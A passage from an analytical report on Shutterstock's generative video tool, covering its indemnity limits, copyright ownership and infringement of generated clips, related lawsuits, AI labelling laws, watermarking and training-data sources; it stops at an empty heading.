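When a third party brings a claim that Shutterstock's warranty covers, Shutterstock undertakes in the 2024 terms to defend the customer and pay the direct damages and reasonable legal fees, up to a limit. The customer has to meet several conditions:

- The customer must not have breached the terms, or any other agreement with Shutterstock.
- The customer must send written notice within five business days of learning of the claim, or of when they reasonably should have learned of it. A threatened claim counts too. The notice has to go by email, with a paper copy to New York by certified mail or courier.
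- The customer must cooperate if Shutterstock decides to take over the defence or settle. Shutterstock doesn't pay for legal work done before it has had a reasonable chance to assess the claim.

The five-day notice rule is probably the easiest to miss. A photographer may email a complaint to a general inbox, or to the client instead of the agency, and the five days could run out before anyone connects the complaint with a Shutterstock clip. This is more likely with a generated clip, because the person complaining has no way to know where it came from.

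Both video licences limit protection to $10,000. For images, the limit is $10,000 with a standard licence and $250,000 with an enhanced one, which makes sense because wider use brings greater exposure. Customers who move up to the enhanced video licence can broadcast to millions of people but get no extra protection. Shutterstock doesn't explain the difference, but it may be cautious because a few seconds of film contain far more to check than a photograph.

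The limit also dates from October 2009, when Shutterstock had 140,000 clips and introduced "up to $10,000 in indemnification" for images and footage, according to a press release republished in *Shutterstock will legally guarantee every file* (Struck, 2009). The same protection would be roughly $15,000 in 2026 prices. The limit includes legal fees, so a contested copyright claim could use it up before any damages are paid. The indemnity doesn't cover lost profits. Shutterstock can also require a customer to stop using a disputed work at the customer's own expense, which could mean pulling a television campaign, and offers only a comparable work in return.

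The 2024 terms set the limit for each licence, but the 2026 accounts describe it as generally covering "any one customer for all claims". An agency with claims against five clips might have $50,000 of protection under the 2024 terms, but only $10,000 under the limit described in the accounts.

*Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in Shutterstock's 2025 annual report, records no material payments for customers' indemnity claims that year, and the company reported none for the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that successful claims over stock works are rare. It is weaker evidence about AI output, because the video tool was less than three months old in June. Shutterstock could also pay several $10,000 claims without calling them material, since its quarterly revenue is $222 million.

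### The indemnity for AI output

Shutterstock first offered indemnity for AI images to selected clients. In May 2023 it indemnified an image that a global technology company had generated for its online developer conference, and soon afterwards it did the same for a cable network's television series. On 6 July 2023 Shutterstock extended the offer to all enterprise customers, who buy through its sales staff under their own contracts.

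A customer had to ask for the protection, and a person then reviewed the image. Shutterstock said it did not check generated images "en masse", the way it checks contributors' uploads. An approved image got the protections that the customer's existing agreement gave to other works. VentureBeat reported that this meant the ordinary warranty, including the condition about the original unaltered form. Shutterstock advertised "full indemnification", but a customer whose contract had a low limit would presumably have had the same limit for AI images.

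Jeff Cunning, then a vice president of product at Shutterstock, told the trade publication Digiday that most reviews took a day or two and that an express option existed. Digiday's *By adding human review of AI content, Shutterstock expands indemnity* also suggested that the offer might be "more of a marketing ploy" than a real risk for the company, given that Shutterstock said it already had permission to use the training images. This suggestion has some merit, because a reviewer can turn down the risky pictures, so Shutterstock only has to insure those that look safe. But customers also benefit from the check, because finding a stray logo before a campaign is much cheaper than finding it afterwards.

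A reviewer can catch obvious problems, such as a famous face or a cartoon character, but cannot compare a cabin with every photograph of a cabin ever taken. The indemnity is therefore most useful for problems that no reviewer could have spotted.

In November 2023, Shutterstock (2023) described two levels of protection as part of TRUST, its framework for ethical AI. Every licence for AI-generated content included protection against "AI training liability", and enterprise users could also get the protections that applied to stock works. Shutterstock didn't define "AI training liability", but it presumably means claims that a developer trained a model on works without permission. Ordinary subscribers apparently had no special protection against a different kind of claim, that a particular picture looks too much like someone's photograph. Shutterstock said at the time that it required its AI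 partners to train only on properly licensed content. It is unknown whether it would make the same promise to every customer for Google's and Runway's video models.

The June 2026 wording is broader. Shutterstock applied the indemnity to "AI-generated content", which would naturally include video because the platform generates both images and video. But its accounts for the same quarter still defined its generative AI content as "images generated from algorithms". That definition may be out of date, as companies often carry such passages from one filing to the next. The indemnity probably covers at least some generated video, but a customer shouldn't rely on it without a contract that names video.

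It is also unclear who qualifies for the indemnity. Shutterstock dropped the word "enterprise" from the June description, but it seems more likely to have been shortening the sentence than opening the indemnity to everyone. In its accounts, Shutterstock lists "increased indemnification protection" among the extras for customers who deal with its sales staff. When Shutterstock (2026) opened the Unlimited plans in July, it promised subscribers AI credits and "commercial licensing" but did not mention an indemnity. By contrast, Adobe defines "Indemnified Firefly Output" in its published stock terms, so its customers can at least look up which results are eligible.

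Shutterstock hasn't published a review time for video. The only guide is the 2023 figure for images, which was a day or two. A clip takes more work to review, since eight seconds at 24 frames a second is 192 frames, possibly with a soundtrack, but watching it would still take only minutes. If images spent most of the review time in a queue, video might not take much longer. An agency that generates a clip on Wednesday for broadcast on Friday would still risk not having the review finished in time.

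### A $150,000 claim

Suppose the agency generates the cabin clip for the travel company and takes a standard licence. The clip runs on social media and reaches 300,000 people, which is within the licence's limit. The travel company then buys television time for it. A photographer sees the commercial, decides the clip copies her best-known picture, and demands $150,000. The figure is plausible because US copyright law allows statutory damages of up to that amount per work for wilful infringement. For simplicity, assume the agency pays the whole sum and that it includes all legal fees.

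The table shows what Shutterstock would pay under the 2024 terms, if they applied to generated clips, and under two possible enterprise contracts. The $100,000 limit in one of those contracts is an invented example.

| Situation | Shutterstock pays | Agency pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard video licence only | $0 | $150,000 |
| Enhanced video licence, all conditions met | $10,000 | $140,000 |
| Enhanced video licence, notice sent too late | $0 | $150,000 |
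| Enterprise contract with a $100,000 limit | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Enterprise contract with unlimited indemnity | $150,000 | $0 |

With only the standard licence, the agency broke the terms as soon as the commercial aired. It then loses the whole indemnity, even if the photographer's complaint is partly about the earlier social media campaign. It also has to reimburse Shutterstock for any costs the breach causes. If she had complained before the broadcast, the agency could have claimed up to $10,000 under the indemnity.

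Buying the enhanced licence before the broadcast solves the permission problem but covers only $10,000, a fifteenth of the loss. The agency probably can't combine its two licences for the clip to get $20,000, because Shutterstock applies the limit "without regard to the number of times" a customer licenses a work. The agency gets the $10,000 only if Shutterstock accepts the edited commercial as close enough to the original file. If the complaint came from a composer about the soundtrack instead of from the photographer, the agency would get nothing.

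If the agency had used a still picture of the cabin under an enhanced image licence, the limit would have been $250,000, and Shutterstock could have covered the entire claim.

An enterprise contract could change the result completely. Shutterstock confirms in its accounts that some customers have higher limits and some have unlimited indemnification. But an enterprise account doesn't guarantee a high limit, and on the 2023 model the agency would also have had to request a human review of the clip. Before the broadcast, the agency would want the contract to state that the indemnity covers generated video, including the sound, and still applies after normal editing.

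The travel company is in a weaker position than the agency. Under the 2024 terms, Shutterstock indemnifies only its own customer and excludes any benefit to third parties. If the photographer sued the travel company, which is quite likely because its name is on the commercial, the company would have to recover the money from the agency. Shutterstock said when it launched the image indemnity that its review would avoid additional risk to customers "or their clients", but that was in a press release. A client that wants protection from Shutterstock itself would need to be named in the agency's contract or license the clip directly.

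## Who owns a generated clip, and can it infringe someone else's rights?

Shutterstock's licence lets the travel company broadcast its cabin clip but doesn't make the company the owner, and possibly nobody owns the clip. The licence is an agreement between the two companies, so Shutterstock can promise not to object to the broadcast even if it has no copyright to enforce. That agreement doesn't bind a rival holiday firm that records the commercial and reuses the cabin footage. To stop the rival from copying the clip under copyright law, the travel company needs a right of its own in it.

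US law often supports Shutterstock's position that nobody can own a model's output, but not for the reason that the company gave contributors.

### The human-authorship rule

US copyright protects only what a human has created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this principle to generative models. In its summary, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025), the Office says that copyright can protect an output "only where a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". Expressive elements are creative choices. In a clip of a cabin at dusk, they include where the cabin stands in the frame and how the light falls on it, but anyone may use the idea of a cabin at dusk.

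Prompts usually fail this test. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the Office's conclusion that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control". The Office tried a detailed prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe. According to the *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* from the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, the picture included what the prompt specified, but the model determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression. It also added clothes beneath the robe and a stray human hand.

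The Office also rejected the argument that revising a prompt many times makes a person the author. It reasoned that each attempt gives the user another picture to accept or reject, but no more control over how the model makes it.

The courts have so far settled only the easy question of whether a machine can be named as the author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with his "Creativity Machine" as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, without comment, which ended the case and left the appeals court's ruling in place (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). But declining an appeal is not a ruling on the merits,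 and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Court could still take up human authorship in another case. An advertising agency would not make Thaler's argument, because it would name its art director as the author.

*Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case in the federal court in Colorado, is closer to that situation. Jason Allen won a state fair art prize with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with the generator Midjourney using hundreds of prompts. According to Mondaq's *It Is Striking, It Is Award-Winning, Is It Entitled to Copyright Protection*, the Copyright Office accepted that Allen's Photoshop edits were original enough to protect. It wouldn't protect the parts that came from Midjourney or Gigapixel AI, an image-enlarging tool, and it refused registration because Allen wouldn't exclude them.

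Allen asked the court for judgment without a trial on 25 August 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. His main argument compared AI tools to cameras, according to the case listing in Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*. Photographers don't design the trees in a landscape, and the Supreme Court accepted in 1884 that a photograph can have an author. But the photographer in that case had posed Oscar Wilde, chosen his costume and arranged the light, while Allen described what he wanted and left the arranging to Midjourney. Government lawyers argued in the U.S. Copyright Office's *US reply brief and cross motion for summary judgment* (2026), filed on 16 January, that Allen picked his favourite from an array of generated images and then "modestly revised" it.

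Judge William Martinez had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. The government seems to have the stronger argument on prompts, but that argument depends on prompts giving users little control. Newer video tools let customers set the opening and closing frames and the look of a product, and each added control makes the comparison with a camera a little more convincing.

### What a rival could copy

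If the travel company made its cabin clip from a prompt alone, the rival could probably take the whole clip, replace the travel company's name with its own and run it. Copyright would still protect any voice-over script or music that a person wrote, and the travel company's logo would remain its trademark. Exclusive rights from Shutterstock wouldn't help much, because Shutterstock would be promising not to license the clip to anyone else, and the rival would be using it without a licence.

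The company has a stronger claim to a clip animated from its own photograph. The Copyright Office accepts that protection can extend to an output in which a human-made work is still perceptible. The photograph's framing and light would be visible in the first seconds, so the rival couldn't reuse those frames. If the camera then travelled round the cabin, the rival could probably copy the back wall, which the model invented. The rival could also make its own clip with the same drifting smoke. This assumes that the company owns the copyright in the photograph. A freelance photographer normally keeps the copyright unless a written contract transfers it.

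Starting from a library photograph doesn't give the travel company the same protection, because the contributor owns the copyright in that photograph. The contributor could object if the rival copied the photograph from the commercial. But if the rival licensed the same photograph from Shutterstock and animated it, neither the contributor nor the travel company would have grounds to object.

The third possibility is a 30-second film that an editor has cut together from many generated clips. The editor's selection and ordering can be protected even when no single clip is. In 2023 the Copyright Office registered the text and the arrangement of the pictures in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova, but not the Midjourney pictures themselves. On the same approach, a rival couldn't reproduce the travel company's film or closely imitate its sequence, but it could copy one four-second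 shot of the cabin into a different film. Creative changes within a shot, such as painting in a figure by hand, might earn some protection, as Allen's Photoshop work did, but trimming a clip or matching its colours probably wouldn't.

The difference matters most when the company wants to sue. A US company generally has to register a work before it can sue over copyright, and the Copyright Office expects applicants to identify and exclude AI-generated material that is more than trivial. An agency that wants protection for an edited film should therefore record what its staff did. A rival often can't tell which parts of a commercial came from a model, and this uncertainty may deter copying more than the law does.

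A clip made from a prompt alone could have an owner under British law but none under US law. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats any recording that can produce a moving image as a film, and makes the producer one of its authors. The producer is the person who undertakes the "arrangements necessary" for making the film, and the definition doesn't require artistic choices. Copyright would probably last 50 years if the clip had no human director, writer or composer.

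It is less clear who would own the clip under British law. The owner could be the travel company that asked for it, Shutterstock, which arranged the service, or Google or Runway, which built the model. In a 2006 case about a computer game, an English judge found that the programmer, not the player, had made the arrangements for the images on screen. A customer who commissions a particular scene for an advertisement has a stronger claim than someone playing a game, but no British court seems to have decided who owns generated video. The Act also has a separate rule for computer-generated pictures, text and music, which the government consulted on abolishing in 2024.

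### How a clip can infringe

A clip that nobody owns can still infringe someone else's rights. In the photographer's claim against the travel company, she would have to prove that the clip copied her picture and is substantially similar to the parts of it that copyright protects. Copyright doesn't give her exclusive rights to log cabins, dusk or chimney smoke, so her case would depend on the combination of angle, framing and light that makes her picture recognisable.

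Someone who paints a cabin without having seen a photographer's picture of one hasn't copied that picture, however close the resemblance. A travel company that generates a similar clip may never have seen the picture either, but the model might have trained on it, and a court could well treat that as the link between the picture and the clip. In the US, copyright infringement doesn't require intent, so a customer who didn't know the picture existed could still be liable, although a court can reduce certain damages for an innocent infringer.

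Image-to-video makes copying much easier to prove. If a designer uploads a photograph from someone else's website and animates it, the opening frame is nearly a duplicate of the original.

Copyright protects "sufficiently distinctive" elements within a work, including comic book characters, under the test from *DC Comics v. Towle*, which Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) quotes. An output can therefore infringe even if it shows a superhero in a pose and setting that never appeared in any film. Leaving the character's name out of the prompt isn't a complete defence. The studios suing Minimax allege that outputs often contain costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt didn't mention.

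Trademark law protects names, logos and other signs that identify a product's maker. A generated hiker wearing a famous shoe brand might suggest that the brand sponsored the holiday. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the UK High Court found Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion, liable for trademark infringement in its outputs. The November 2025 finding was narrow and concerned early versions of the model that had reproduced the watermarks of the stock agency Getty Images. Customers can usually spot a stray watermark, so this is one of the easier risks to manage.

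Nobody holds copyright in a face, so a real person who appears in a clip would rely on other laws, such as the publicity rights that many US states recognise. In some states these also cover the voice. In 1988 a federal appeals court allowed the singer Bette Midler to sue Ford over a commercial in which another singer imitated her. An agency that prompts for a voice "like" a star's is doing something similar. An accidental resemblance is a weaker basis for a claim, since the advertiser wasn't trying to use anyone's identity. State laws vary so much that the Copyright Office recommended a federal law on digital replicas in July 2024.

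Whether a developer was allowed to train on someone's work is a separate question from whether a clip infringes. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a federal court in Manhattan is about to consider whether training is "fair use", an exception for certain unlicensed copying. Even if training was lawful, highly recognisable outputs could create liability, as the law firm Shumaker notes in *AI Copyright Showdown*. Conversely, a clip of an ordinary cabin that resembles nobody's work doesn't seem to become an infringing copy simply because the developer trained the model unlawfully.

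### The studios against Midjourney and MiniMax

Hollywood studios brought the biggest cases about outputs. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. then filed its own suit, which the court later joined to theirs. According to *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), the studios claim that Midjourney infringed both by copying their characters in training and by distributing copies of them to subscribers in images and videos.

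No court has yet decided whether Midjourney infringed anything. Midjourney demanded all the prompts and outputs that the studios had used in preparing their complaint, but on 15 June 2026 the court ruled that the studios don't have to disclose prompts that failed to produce the material they are suing over. Those prompts might have helped Midjourney if they showed that its model took hundreds of attempts to draw a studio's character, though even a single infringing copy can be enough for liability.

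In July Midjourney challenged another part of the case, the claim that it is responsible for its users' infringement. It relied on *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court decision of 25 March about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement* (Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler, 2026) explains that a provider is now liable for users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service that was tailored to infringement or had no other commercially significant use. *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) notes that OpenAI had already succeeded with a similar strategy.

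The studios replied that Midjourney was misreading the decision and that it still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). By then a magistrate judge had approved an arrangement for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a full copy of its image and video training data. The data mainly matters for the training claim, but it could also help the studios show that a particular output copied a particular film.

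The case against MiniMax is closer to Shutterstock's situation because the Chinese company's Hailuo AI service makes images and short videos from prompts. MiniMax advertised it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued over training and outputs, and also claimed that MiniMax encouraged its users to infringe. The company had put the studios' characters in its own advertisements. It also sponsored tutorials that showed how to make clips such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park", according to the law firm Offit Kurman.

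On 22 May 2026 Judge Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the case. He found that the complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for protection, and that sample outputs plausibly showed that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted", as quoted by Loeb & Loeb. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss* (2026) adds that his opinion includes one of the alleged copies, an image of R2-D2 and C-3PO from *Star Wars*. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the ruling only lets the studios try to prove their case. But MiniMax's advertising made the contributory claim fairly easy to sustain after *Cox*, because promoting infringement can still create liability under that decision.

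The suits also raise a more basic question that *Cox* doesn't settle, which is whether the customer or the company makes the copy when the customer types a prompt and the company's computers produce a picture of Darth Vader. If the customer makes it, the generator is more like a video recorder, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that Sony could sell those even though some buyers would use them to infringe. But if the company makes it, the company is a direct infringer whether or not it encouraged anyone. The studios argue that the company makes the copy. They have a reasonable point, since the customer supplies a sentence and the company's model supplies nearly everything visible.

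### What the cases imply for a business user

The cases against Midjourney and MiniMax involve companies that run generators, not agencies or advertisers. But if those companies win because *Cox* protects the supplier of a tool, rights holders who want compensation may have to sue the people who publish the clips.

Such claims can be hard to prove, even against a business user. A freelance artist alleged that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers derived from his artwork. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a federal judge in New York dismissed the claims in July 2026 because the artist hadn't shown substantial similarity, though the dismissal may not be final. Our hypothetical photographer would face the same difficulty with her cabin, but Disney would have little trouble showing that a clip contains Spider-Man.

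Other image cases matter less for a customer's own clips. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists sued several developers, including Runway, mainly over model training. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) describes outputs "in the style" of the artists' work, but copyright doesn't protect style by itself. Most claims in Getty Images' US case against Stability AI survived a motion to dismiss in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026). Both cases could affect the price or availability of models that Shutterstock resells.

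Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that courts will probably have to compare each output separately with the original work. It also quotes lawyer Randall McCarthy, who argues that a generated picture may be only a draft that the user then changes. This is mildly reassuring for agencies that generate dozens of clips and broadcast one, because rights holders rarely see the drafts, although a draft can technically be an infringing copy. The published version deserves most of the checking, and a reverse image search on a few of its frames is an easy precaution.

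### Duties to label synthetic video

Even an original, properly licensed clip may need an AI label. The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026 and places separate duties on the provider of a generator and on businesses that use it. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply with their duty. If that extension applied to Shutterstock's tool, which launched in April, it has now expired.

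| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider of the generator | Mark output so that software can detect it as AI-generated | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for existing generators |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Business using the generator | Disclose deepfakes to viewers | 2 August 2026 |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Whoever produces or creates an advertisement | Disclose AI-generated performers conspicuously | 9 June 2026 |
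| California's AI Transparency Act | Developers of generators with over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in output and offer visible ones | 2 August 2026 |

Under the EU Act, a provider can be a company that has someone else develop a system and sells it under its own name. Shutterstock therefore might be the provider of the video generator even though Google and Runway built the models, and the agency that makes the commercial would be the user. The Act can also apply to companies outside Europe when people use the output in Europe. For a large company, fines for breaching Article 50 can be as high as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

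The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It includes AI-made video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An imaginary cabin in unnamed mountains probably falls outside this definition. If the travel company presents the clip as a cabin customers can book, the clip probably needs a disclosure and may also be misleading under ordinary advertising law. The Act allows a lighter disclosure for evidently creative or fictional works, so that it doesn't spoil the viewing.

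New York's rule, by contrast, may apply if the woman drinking coffee on the porch is invented, because she could then count as a synthetic performer. An advertiser who knows she is AI-generated has to say so in the commercial. The penalty is only $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, so the embarrassment might hurt a large brand more than the fine.

### Watermarks and Content Credentials

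Developers have two main ways to mark a file for software to detect. An invisible watermark changes the picture itself by amounts too small to notice. A simple, older version of the method gives the idea. The developer generates a secret pattern that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel at random, multiplies it by a small strength α, and adds it to the frame. To check a frame, the detector multiplies the brightness of each pixel, measured from the frame's average, by the secret pattern and takes the average of the results:

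D = (1/N) Σ sᵢ yᵢ

Here N is the number of pixels, sᵢ is the pattern's value at pixel i, and yᵢ is the brightness there. In an unmarked frame the positive and negative products nearly cancel, so D is typically within about σ/√N of zero, where σ measures how much brightness varies across the frame. In a marked frame D is close to α.

A 720p frame has 921,600 pixels, the square root of which is 960. If brightness runs from 0 to 255 and σ is 50, the typical error is 50/960, or about 0.05. A watermark with α = 1 changes each pixel by a single brightness level, which nobody would see, but gives a score about 19 times the typical error. Cropping the frame to a quarter of its area doubles the error, but the mark is still easy to detect if the detector can line up the pattern.

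Resizing and rotation disrupt that alignment. Google's SynthID watermark therefore uses a pair of trained neural networks, one to add the mark and one to find it. Developers train such networks on images they have compressed, cropped or recoloured, so that the mark survives ordinary editing. A determined attacker may still be able to remove it, and one company's detector generally can't find another company's watermark.

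Content Credentials take the other approach and attach a signed record to the file. They follow a standard called C2PA, after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The generator writes a statement of which tool made the clip and when, and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs both with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the clip has changed since. Editing software that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the record becomes a history of the file.

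Content Credentials are easy to lose. A social media site may discard the record when it compresses an upload, so a missing credential isn't evidence that a clip is real. A valid credential shows only who signed the record and what they stated. It doesn't prove that the clip is truthful or that it infringes nobody's rights. Some developers also use a watermark, because it can survive after the signed record is lost.

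Shutterstock said in October 2023 that it had joined the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes Content Credentials, and that it "intends to integrate" the C2PA standard into its AI tools. It planned to certify each asset with secure information about its creation, authorship and edit history. It launched the video generator two and a half years later, and neither the April nor the June 2026 announcement mentions credentials or watermarks.

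Clips might carry a supplier's marks anyway. Google says it puts SynthID watermarks in its Veo models' output, and Runway has adopted C2PA for its generated video. If Shutterstock converts files before customers download them, a watermark would probably survive, but a signed C2PA record would be lost unless Shutterstock preserved or replaced it. Nobody appears to have published a test, but a customer could look for a C2PA record by opening a downloaded clip in a public Content Credentials checker.

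## What were the models trained on, and what do contributors earn?

Content Credentials can record which model made a clip, but not whose videos the developer used to train that model. Shutterstock sells training data to Runway, so some contributors' work has probably gone into the Runway models that Shutterstock's customers now use. Shutterstock's library is very unlikely to be the only source of training data. YouTube creators are suing Runway for allegedly downloading their videos without permission, and Google has confirmed that it trains Veo on YouTube uploads. Contributors get a share of what Shutterstock earns from training data, but the only published estimate of their earnings is less than a cent per image.

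### Selling data and reselling models

Data licensing means selling AI developers the right to train models on a collection of works. Shutterstock has sold such collections, which it calls datasets, since July 2021. Developers get the files with keywords, descriptions and sometimes the location or the broad age, gender and ethnicity of the people shown. The text is a large part of the value because developers of text-to-video models need captions. The licence covers training only, so developers can't use a photograph from a dataset in an advertisement. Shutterstock leaves its premium collections out of the datasets and doesn't share the names of contributors or of the people they photographed.

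Smaller developers can start with a cheaper "research license" and buy a commercial one later. Lightricks (2024), an Israeli creative software company, took the first research license to train its open-source video model on Shutterstock's HD and 4K footage.

Shutterstock also sells access to finished models, so Runway is both its customer and its supplier. In Runway's customer story, Shutterstock's staff say the multi-year data deal of early 2024 "laid the foundation" for adding Runway's models to Shutterstock's products. When Shutterstock began selling custom datasets and expert ratings of model output, Michelle Kwon, Runway's head of operations and partnerships, said that Shutterstock's feedback had helped improve Runway's technology (Shutterstock, 2025).

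Four weeks before the video generator's launch, Shutterstock (2026) listed Runway, OpenAI, the image-model developer Black Forest Labs and the audio company ElevenLabs among the businesses it supports with data. It didn't name Google. In April 2024, Reuters cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter in reporting that Google had also made a deal for Shutterstock's library, but nothing public connects that deal to Veo.

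A model offered on Shutterstock's site was not necessarily trained on Shutterstock's library. Runway's probably was, in part, but neither company has disclosed how many clips Runway licensed, which of its models used them, or what fraction of the training data they made up.

### Runway and the YouTube videos

Runway has disclosed very little about the rest. When it released its Gen-3 model in June 2024, co-founder Anastasis Germanidis told TechCrunch that the company used "curated, internal datasets" and wouldn't be more specific.

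A month later, 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission* drew on a leaked spreadsheet to describe a company-wide effort at Runway to collect videos from popular creators and brands, as well as pirated films. The channels included those of Disney, Netflix and Pixar, according to Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on ‘thousands’ of YouTube videos*. A former employee told 404 Media that staff listed the videos they wanted in the spreadsheet, and that Runway then downloaded them through proxy software to avoid detection. YouTube pointed Engadget to an earlier comment that such use would be a "clear violation" of its terms.

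Runway didn't answer 404 Media's questions. PetaPixel's *Runway Trained Its Video AI By Scraping Popular Photography YouTubers* (2024) noted that the company had apparently started blocking the names of several YouTubers in prompts. The article also cautioned that Runway may have filtered out some of the listed videos before training. So the spreadsheet is good evidence of what Runway wanted to collect, but weaker evidence of what Gen-3 was trained on. Some of the collecting may also have happened before the Shutterstock deal.

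In September 2025 The Atlantic published a larger investigation. According to the journalism organisation iMEdD, it found at least 15 million YouTube videos in more than a dozen datasets that technology companies, including Runway, had compiled or used. The figure covers all the companies together. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces a note in which The Atlantic warned users of its search tool that developers could have left out any given video.

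Three lawsuits followed within ten days in February 2026. Ace Cam sued Runway in New York on 18 February, according to AI Law Wiki's *Businessing LLC v Runway AI Inc*. David Vance Gardner, a YouTube creator in Los Angeles, sued in California on 23 February. On 27 February the company behind Ali Spagnola's YouTube channel, which has more than 2.5 million subscribers, also sued in New York. Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creator Sues AI Video Generator Over Video Scraping* (2026) reports that suit's central accusation, that Runway used a video-downloading program to get past YouTube's controls.

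The plaintiffs are suing over how Runway allegedly got the files, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. A ruling that training is fair use therefore wouldn't necessarily end their cases. In *Gardner v. Runway* (2026), Gardner argues that YouTube lets viewers stream videos but withholds the underlying files. He adds that YouTube lets outside AI developers train on a video only if its creator has switched on a setting that is off by default.

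The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of bypassing a lock, and Gardner estimates that more than a million people and companies could join his proposed class. At the minimum rate, one violation for each of a million members would come to $200 million.

In March 2026 a judge consolidated the two New York cases (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion to Consolidate Actions*, 2026). By early November a New York federal judge had refused to dismiss what appears to be the combined case, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. The judge found the allegations sufficient for now but has not decided whether they are true. At the end of August, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) still listed Gardner's case as pending.

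Other judges have recently let similar claims proceed against makers of video models. A judge ruled against Snap in August, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), and ByteDance and Apple lost comparable motions in October, according to its *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Runway is therefore unlikely to have the claim dismissed on a technicality, and it could then have to show the plaintiffs what it downloaded.

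Runway has been more forthcoming about its legal position in a separate case over still pictures. EVOX Productions is suing Runway, Stability AI and others over about 104,000 photographs of cars, which it licenses. On 12 October 2026 the defendants asked the court to dismiss the claims, according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). They argued that training was fair use, that EVOX had sued too late, and that the outputs copied only a photographic "look". By arguing fair use, Runway is defending training without a licence as lawful. It isn't admitting the accusation, since defendants often argue that they would win even if an accusation were true.

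All the detailed evidence about training data for video concerns Gen-3, while Shutterstock's customers probably use Gen-4.5. Developers commonly reuse old training data for new models, but Runway could have replaced Gen-3's data.

### Google and YouTube

Google owns YouTube, so it doesn't have to bypass anything to use the site's videos. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, said in April 2024 that "some portion" of them might go into training models such as Gemini. In June 2025 Google confirmed to CNBC that it trains both Gemini and Veo 3 on YouTube videos. Creators can refuse to let Runway use their videos, but TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’* reported that they can't opt out of Google's training.

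Google says it uses only a subset of videos and honours its agreements with creators and media companies. That subset could still be very large. Thubron, in *YouTube creators unaware Google uses their videos to train AI*, puts the platform's total at more than 20 billion videos, and one percent of that would be more than 200 million. Google has not confirmed what it used for Veo 3.1, but it would be surprising if it had stopped using YouTube between two closely related versions.

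Independent musicians sued Google in March 2026, alleging that it trained its music model Lyria 3 on their YouTube uploads. Google responded that YouTube's terms of service grant it a broad licence that extends to AI training, according to the OECD's *Google Sued Over Alleged Unauthorized AI Training on YouTube Music* (2026). Net Influencer notes that Google has not confirmed that it used YouTube for Lyria. If the licence argument succeeds, it should help Google with Veo too, but it doesn't cover clips uploaded from other people's films, because uploaders can't license rights they don't own.

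A California law required developers of generative AI to publish descriptions of their training data by 1 January 2026 and again with each later release, according to AGORA's summary, *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Neither Runway nor Google appears to have published one for its video models, though such a page would be easy to miss. Even a compliant description might list only types of source, so contributors couldn't tell from it how much of a model's training data came from Shutterstock.

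### The 2023 pledge

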